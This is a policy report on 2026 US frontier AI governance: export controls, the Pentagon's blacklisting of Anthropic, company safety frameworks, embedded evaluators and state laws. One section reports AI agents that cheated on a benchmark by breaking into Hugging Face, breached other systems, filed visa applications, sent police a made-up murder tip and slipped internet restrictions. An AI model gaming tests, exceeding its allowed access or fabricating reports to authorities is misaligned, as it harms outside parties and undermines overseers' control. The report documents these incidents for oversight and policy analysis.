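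OpenAI described a request, and neither its announcement nor the published accounts of it mention a legal order, so the preview was formally voluntary. A limited first release is not unusual for a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic had chosen to release Mythos Preview that way in April, and OpenAI supported mandatory government testing before release, so it might have accepted some delay without pressure.

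The timing strongly suggests that pressure played a part. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced a direct competitor to switch off a model that customers were already using, after that competitor reportedly turned down a request. OpenAI could see that a limited release with the government's approval was safer than a full release without it. The evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has published a threat against OpenAI. But the company accepted a limited release that it openly disagreed with, saying this was the quickest way to a full one.

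By July officials were publicly linking voluntary requests to compulsory orders. At the House hearing Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" and can restrict a model's spread if its developer does not take the voluntary route in Order 14409. When OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 more widely, the White House could truthfully say that the company had not needed permission, but Kessler's answer suggests that the bureau would consider using its binding powers against a company that skipped the voluntary process.

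### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude began several months before the export controls. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes what followed.

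On February 27, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3, citing a significant supply-chain risk and an urgent national security interest. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

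Hegseth could cut off Anthropic without giving up frontier AI because the Pentagon had other suppliers. In July 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as to Anthropic. On the night of the February announcement, Altman said that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws that Congress passed to keep saboteurs and spies out of government systems. No American company had publicly received such a designation before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The two laws define the risk differently, and most of the litigation has been about that difference.

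Section 3252 of Title 10 is narrower than the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers military information systems and concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 act concerns the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product. A designation under the 2018 act can also extend to civilian agencies after a review.

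Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts:

- March 26: Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation under Section 3252. She also blocked Trump's instruction that all federal agencies stop using Claude.
- April 8: The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case.
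- August 27: Lin ruled for Anthropic and set the Section 3252 designation aside.
- September 25: The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

Lin found that openly enforcing contract limits is not sabotage by an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had acted without first giving the company a chance to respond. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she had called the government's position "really troubling" at a hearing in July. In her view, officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no reason they could articulate for thinking it would sabotage its own model.

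Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and that this amounts to manipulating how the product works. The case therefore depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions and said it did not dispute the conclusions in the San Francisco case. But it saw no link between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had kept seeking the company's business through years of that advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed.

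Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" is listed with sabotage and malicious acts and should carry a similar meaning. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a reason to blacklist it (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The government's practical argument deserves more sympathy than its choice of statute. A military that depends on a model in an operation has good reason to worry if the supplier can decide what the model will refuse to do. No buyer has to accept terms it dislikes, and if the Pentagon had only ended its contract, Anthropic would have had much less to sue over. But the designation also restricted what other companies may buy when they work for the Pentagon. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break"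 over a slow review of each use of Claude. It also doubted that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation any less.

Henderson's reading still seems better, because the majority's has few obvious limits. As lawyers point out in the National Law Review, a software company that can send updates, or cut off a customer who does not pay, could now count as a supply-chain risk. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In June the Commerce Department treated a weakness in such refusals as a national security danger, while the Pentagon was defending a designation based on refusals it considered too strong. The two departments worried about different uses, but a developer has to satisfy both with the same model.

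In October, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties asked the court to reconsider (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their brief). They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion four days before making the formal determination meant to support it, and they called this a sign of pretext. They also pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos despite calling its maker a risk.

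Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing in October (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18, the government told the full court that the case raised no issue of broad legal importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample to predict from. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and excluding it from defense contracts, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

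No law required Anthropic to sell its models for every lawful use, but its refusal to do so had consequences well beyond losing the sale. Other developers that negotiate with the Pentagon now know this, and it may affect which limits they ask for.

### The three cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Pentagon designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used | Export controls, through an "is informed" letter | None cited publicly; a request from officials | Two laws on supply-chain risk in procurement |
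| Notice given | A request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, by the account of a source close to Anthropic | Talks before the launch | Failed contract talks, then a social media announcement four days before the formal decision |
| Published reasons | None in the letter; officials explained themselves later in the press | No formal finding made public | A formal determination of supply-chain risk |
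| Route of appeal | A lawsuit; one customer filed and then dropped it | No order to appeal; OpenAI could decline | Lawsuits in two courts, one for each law |
| How it ended | Controls withdrawn after 18 days, with a right to reimpose them | OpenAI later released the model more widely | Unresolved: one designation set aside, the other upheld, rehearing sought |

The Pentagon's case left by far the best public record, because the procurement laws required a written determination that Anthropic could challenge in court. Judges examined the government's reasons and disagreed about them in published opinions. Nothing similar happened with the export controls, and the GPT-5.6 request produced no government document for a court to examine.

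But courts are slow compared with how quickly AI companies replace their models. After Hegseth's determination, Anthropic waited 23 days for its first temporary relief, longer than the export controls lasted, and almost six months for Lin's final ruling. A company whose newest model is offline loses customers every day and may have a better model ready before a judge decides. In June, agreeing to terms with Lutnick was a faster way for Anthropic to get Fable 5 back than winning in court, even if its legal case was strong.

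## Companies' own safety policies and the incidents of 2026

Officials intervened in only a few frontier releases in 2026. For the rest, the developer decided whether a model was safe enough to train and release, usually under a safety framework it had written itself. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

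### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. Tests show whether a model can do it. If it can, the company must put certain safeguards in place, and a named person or committee decides whether they are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each subject, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the danger from known ways to cause such harm, and needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level creates a new way to cause such harm, and needs safeguards during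 development even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A new model goes through four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can ask for deeper tests, including by outsiders, before judging whether the model has crossed a threshold.
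3. If it has, staff report on the planned safeguards, and the group recommends release, more testing or stronger protection.
4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive or his designee also appoints the advisory group's members and can decide without consulting them, so the board is the main internal check on his decisions.

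OpenAI's standard for safeguards is also loose. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this phrase could fit any level of danger. An outsider who thought OpenAI had released a model too early would struggle to prove that the company had broken its own rule.

### The Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

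Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. The policy requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

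On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

In further testing, experts set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. After these results, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. In the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra had refused 91.5% of requests, leaving about one in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards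 might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company published an unwelcome result within a day of reaching it, delayed parts of Astra's development and added safeguards. But smaller-scale work continued under the new controls, and on August 28, four days before the designation, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had been holding back.

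OpenAI can argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then, which is all the rule requires. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the 2025 framework gives detailed standards only for the High level. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still preparing the new version in mid-August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and does not appear to have published it before designating Astra. The public had only the September announcement's outline of what a Critical model needs.

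### Who can change the rules

OpenAI can change its framework through the same process it uses for releases, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or his designee decides. The framework already lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

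Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) often. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8. In May, Anthropic changed one of the policy's capability thresholds.

Frequent revision makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but a company that can rewrite a threshold shortly before a model reaches it is less constrained than it would be under a fixed rule. Some states now require large developers to publish their frameworks, which gives outsiders something to enforce, but the companies still write most of the contents.

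### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

The original RSP required stricter safeguards for more capable models. It "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but by the time the trials finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that government had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest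 requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The other reason was competition. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

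Anthropic replaced the pledge with separate statements of what it will do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports explain why the company went ahead with development and release, and cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks.

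Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises could be trusted (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, particularly if other developers did not match it. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that piece answered that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

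Both accounts may be accurate. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, but employees could still have believed it was binding and said so. Williams and Freund at first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more favorably, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still think a report calling a risk unacceptable would cause much less alarm than a pause would. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

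Anthropic has a strong case that it could not sensibly stop alone. But it restructured the policy before its models reached the highest levels, where compliance would have been hardest. The pledge therefore lasted only while it was fairly easy to keep, which should lower confidence in similar pledges at other companies.

### The agents that reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 700 agents took part. That summer, Anthropic's models also breached three organizations' systems during misconfigured tests. Anthropic's agents also submitted the 20 visa applications that Clayton cited in October and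 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder.

| Incident in 2026 | Event | Developer found out | Those affected found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16, without OpenAI's help | July 16 |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | By July 30 | Unclear | July 30 |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | By October 8 | October 8 | By October 9 |
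| False murder tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | By October 9 |

The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. Those for the three organizations come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) gives the dates on which Anthropic told the State Department and the police.

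The 19 visa applications were more likely submitted in August 2026 than in August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* and the New York Times report that MeriTalk cites both give the 2026 date. PJ Media gives the 2025 date, which would make the delay over a year.

The Hugging Face disclosure led to a series of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, a figure no court has yet tested.

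Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had been monitoring its riskiest training runs but not every run in which a model could use tools.

Anthropic found most of its less serious cases by searching old transcripts. It began the search in July with cybersecurity tests and only later looked at ordinary tasks such as filling in forms. If the 2026 dates are right, its agents submitted 19 of the visa applications after the search had begun and the company had disclosed the three breaches.

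Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip and another nine to tell the police. A legal duty to report within, say, three days of discovery would have shortened the delay by less than a week, while better monitoring could have shortened it by more than two months. The harm was small in this case because a spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it and the State Department processed none of the visa forms. But a company could take just as long to notice a more damaging intrusion.

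### What the companies paused, and why

No official is known to have ordered any of the following measures.

| When | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-August | OpenAI paused a late stage of training for two weeks on models it meant to release | The Hugging Face attack |
| August 7 | OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Its own tests of Astra |
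| By the end of August | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Apparently the breaches it disclosed in July |
| Late September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent that got past internet restrictions |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests |
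| October | Anthropic cut off live internet access in all internal evaluations | The visa forms and similar cases |

Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces OpenAI's September pause to an incident on September 20. The Associated Press instead links the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks.

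These measures show that a developer will sometimes make real sacrifices for safety. OpenAI says its August changes caused great expense and delay, and it estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The best evidence that a company can restrain itself is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned release, because of a test result. The August 7 pause also came before any known harm from Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

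The other four measures followed intrusions into systems outside the companies, or an agent's escape from its restrictions. OpenAI could have extended its monitoring to every run with tools before July, and Anthropic could have cut off internet access in all its tests before an agent applied for a visa, but both waited until something had gone wrong. Even the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came within weeks of an incident, when OpenAI was under heavy public pressure, so the test results may not have been the only reason for it.

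The written policies are also poor predictors of which companies paused. Anthropic had dropped its pledge in February but still stopped some of its work that summer. OpenAI's policy required it to halt development of a Critical model, but the company interpreted this narrowly and continued some of the work. Managers' judgment and the shock of an incident seem to have mattered more than the text of the policies. This count probably understates the frameworks' effect, because a company that delays a model after a bad test may never announce it. On the public record, though, companies mostly slowed down after an intrusion, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

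### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could have helped with the Hugging Face incident in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has since become one of these evaluators, so it has an interest in the argument. But the attack did happen during internal testing, before any outside check on a finished model.

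Companies had already given an outside group, METR, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also shared private information about how they monitored those models, but METR could publish only the parts they approved.

Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe it. OpenAI announced its own program, with four evaluators, on November 16. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarizes Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which the table compares with METR's at Anthropic.

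| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to speak as they would to colleagues | Only employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Publishing | Anthropic has given up its right to block reports but can ask for narrow redactions | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

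Both evaluators may tell the public how redactions affected their reports. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is right on the published terms, but OpenAI calls the program a first phase, and Apollo presents it as a step toward broader rights.

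The other evaluators have narrower roles or closer business ties. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they review. At OpenAI, the interpretability company Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will examine one large training run, and Transluce, another research group, will spend six weeks reviewing tests for deception and similar behavior.

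Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, and an evaluator who can only meet approved employees may never hear from those colleagues.

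By early December the evaluators had contracts, but OpenAI's program was too new to have produced much. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared on November 13, so its six-week pilot could not end before late December. Apollo's four-month pilot will run until at least March 2027 (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that these arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. The terms announced so far let evaluators investigate and publish, but none is known to let them delay a training run or a release.

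## State laws and how they were negotiated

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can sue those that do not. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which apply from January 1, 2027.

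### How SB 53 turns a promise into a rule

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates.

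A large developer's framework must explain how it manages "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in the incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
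- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The company must follow the framework it writes, but the act does not set the thresholds or a minimum standard for safeguards. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, developers only have to describe whether and how they manage these risks.

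The company can also rewrite its framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 would not stop a developer from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February. On a plain reading, a developer could weaken its framework just before releasing a model and explain the change afterwards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should let agencies set minimum safety measures and hold companies to them.

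The penalty may also encourage vague promises, such as OpenAI's to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, because they are harder to enforce.

### Reports, whistleblowers and penalties

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months, unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule.

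All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
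2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior.

The first three require actual harm. The deadline also depends on when the company discovers the incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that the act does not define "discover".

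SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish an employee for reporting it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

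SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees. SB 53 does not include outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell, so it would not clearly help the two people who believe OpenAI fired them over their contact with evaluators.

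Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it could apply to. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much stricter. Scott Wiener, the state senator who also wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have:

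- required a safety protocol before training began, and the ability to shut a model down;
- required developers to assess risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release;
- prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm;
- created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models.

The bill would also have required developers to get annual outside audits from January 2026 (LegiPlex bill digest). Critics objected to new liability for harm caused by AI and to rules that would have made cloud companies verify their customers, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

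Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. Newsom's stated reason is hard to reconcile with his decision a year later to sign SB 53, which also covers only the largest models.

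After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Its March 2025 draft recommended making companies disclose risks, having an independent third party evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers, and considering a system for reporting harmful models to the government, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

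SB 53 adopted most of this, but not mandatory outside evaluation. An earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement during the 2025 session. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which records the bill's successive versions, shows other changes. Developers no longer had to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", only how they "approached" each subject. Whistleblower protection narrowed from employees in general to those with safety duties. Incident reports would go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general, who also lost the power to update a key definition. The state's technology department may now only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

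Some amendments made the bill stronger. Lawmakers added the summaries of internal risks, extended incident reporting to smaller frontier developers, and let whistleblowers report any violation of the act. They also gave companies a way to avoid duplicate reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can choose to follow that instead. A developer that opts in and then fails to meet the federal standard breaks California law, so a voluntary federal document could become binding.

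Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature floor analysis: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, before the final vote. OpenAI and similar companies had concerns about it, Broadband Breakfast reports. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that was meaningful and that the governor would sign.

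A second Assembly analysis called the result "very light-touch". The shutdown requirement, the audits, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the new agency were gone. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). This objection was partly valid for open models, because a developer cannot recall them, but it does not explain why the audits were dropped.

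### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature also started with a stricter bill. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*).

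Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that lawmakers pass amendments she had negotiated with them (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*). In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, and the two states now require the same frameworks and release reports (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

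New York kept some requirements of its own. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and they share the cost of running the disclosure system, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech News' *What the RAISE Act Does*.

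*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026) describes a new office inside the department that can write regulations. This may be the most important difference from SB 53, most of which California can change only by passing a new statute. New York's officials can fill in details themselves, so they could respond faster if companies publish empty frameworks.

### Illinois requires audits, and California prepares auditors

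Illinois went beyond both states with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as July 7, but JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that he signed it on a Monday, which was July 6.

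The act largely follows the California and New York laws, but from January 1, 2028, large developers must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. They must give the auditor access, keep records and publish information about the results (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). California's lawmakers removed the same audit duty from SB 53, where it would have started two years later.

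A compliance audit can catch a company that promises to test every model for weapons knowledge and then skips one, but it is less useful when a company keeps a weak promise, because companies still write their own frameworks.

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405 (CIO Dive). SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations", which a California State Assembly analysis calls "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system exceeds the minimum legal requirements. The group Fathom sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

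Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary. But the standards start to define who counts as independent, which the White House Accord left open. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, has warned that evaluators have a potential conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies they evaluate (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). A registry can make auditors disclose or avoid some conflicts, but it cannot remove this conflict while the companies choose and pay the auditors.

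| Law | Who is covered | What is due | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, release reports, summaries of internal risks, incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, large developers only | January 1, 2026 |
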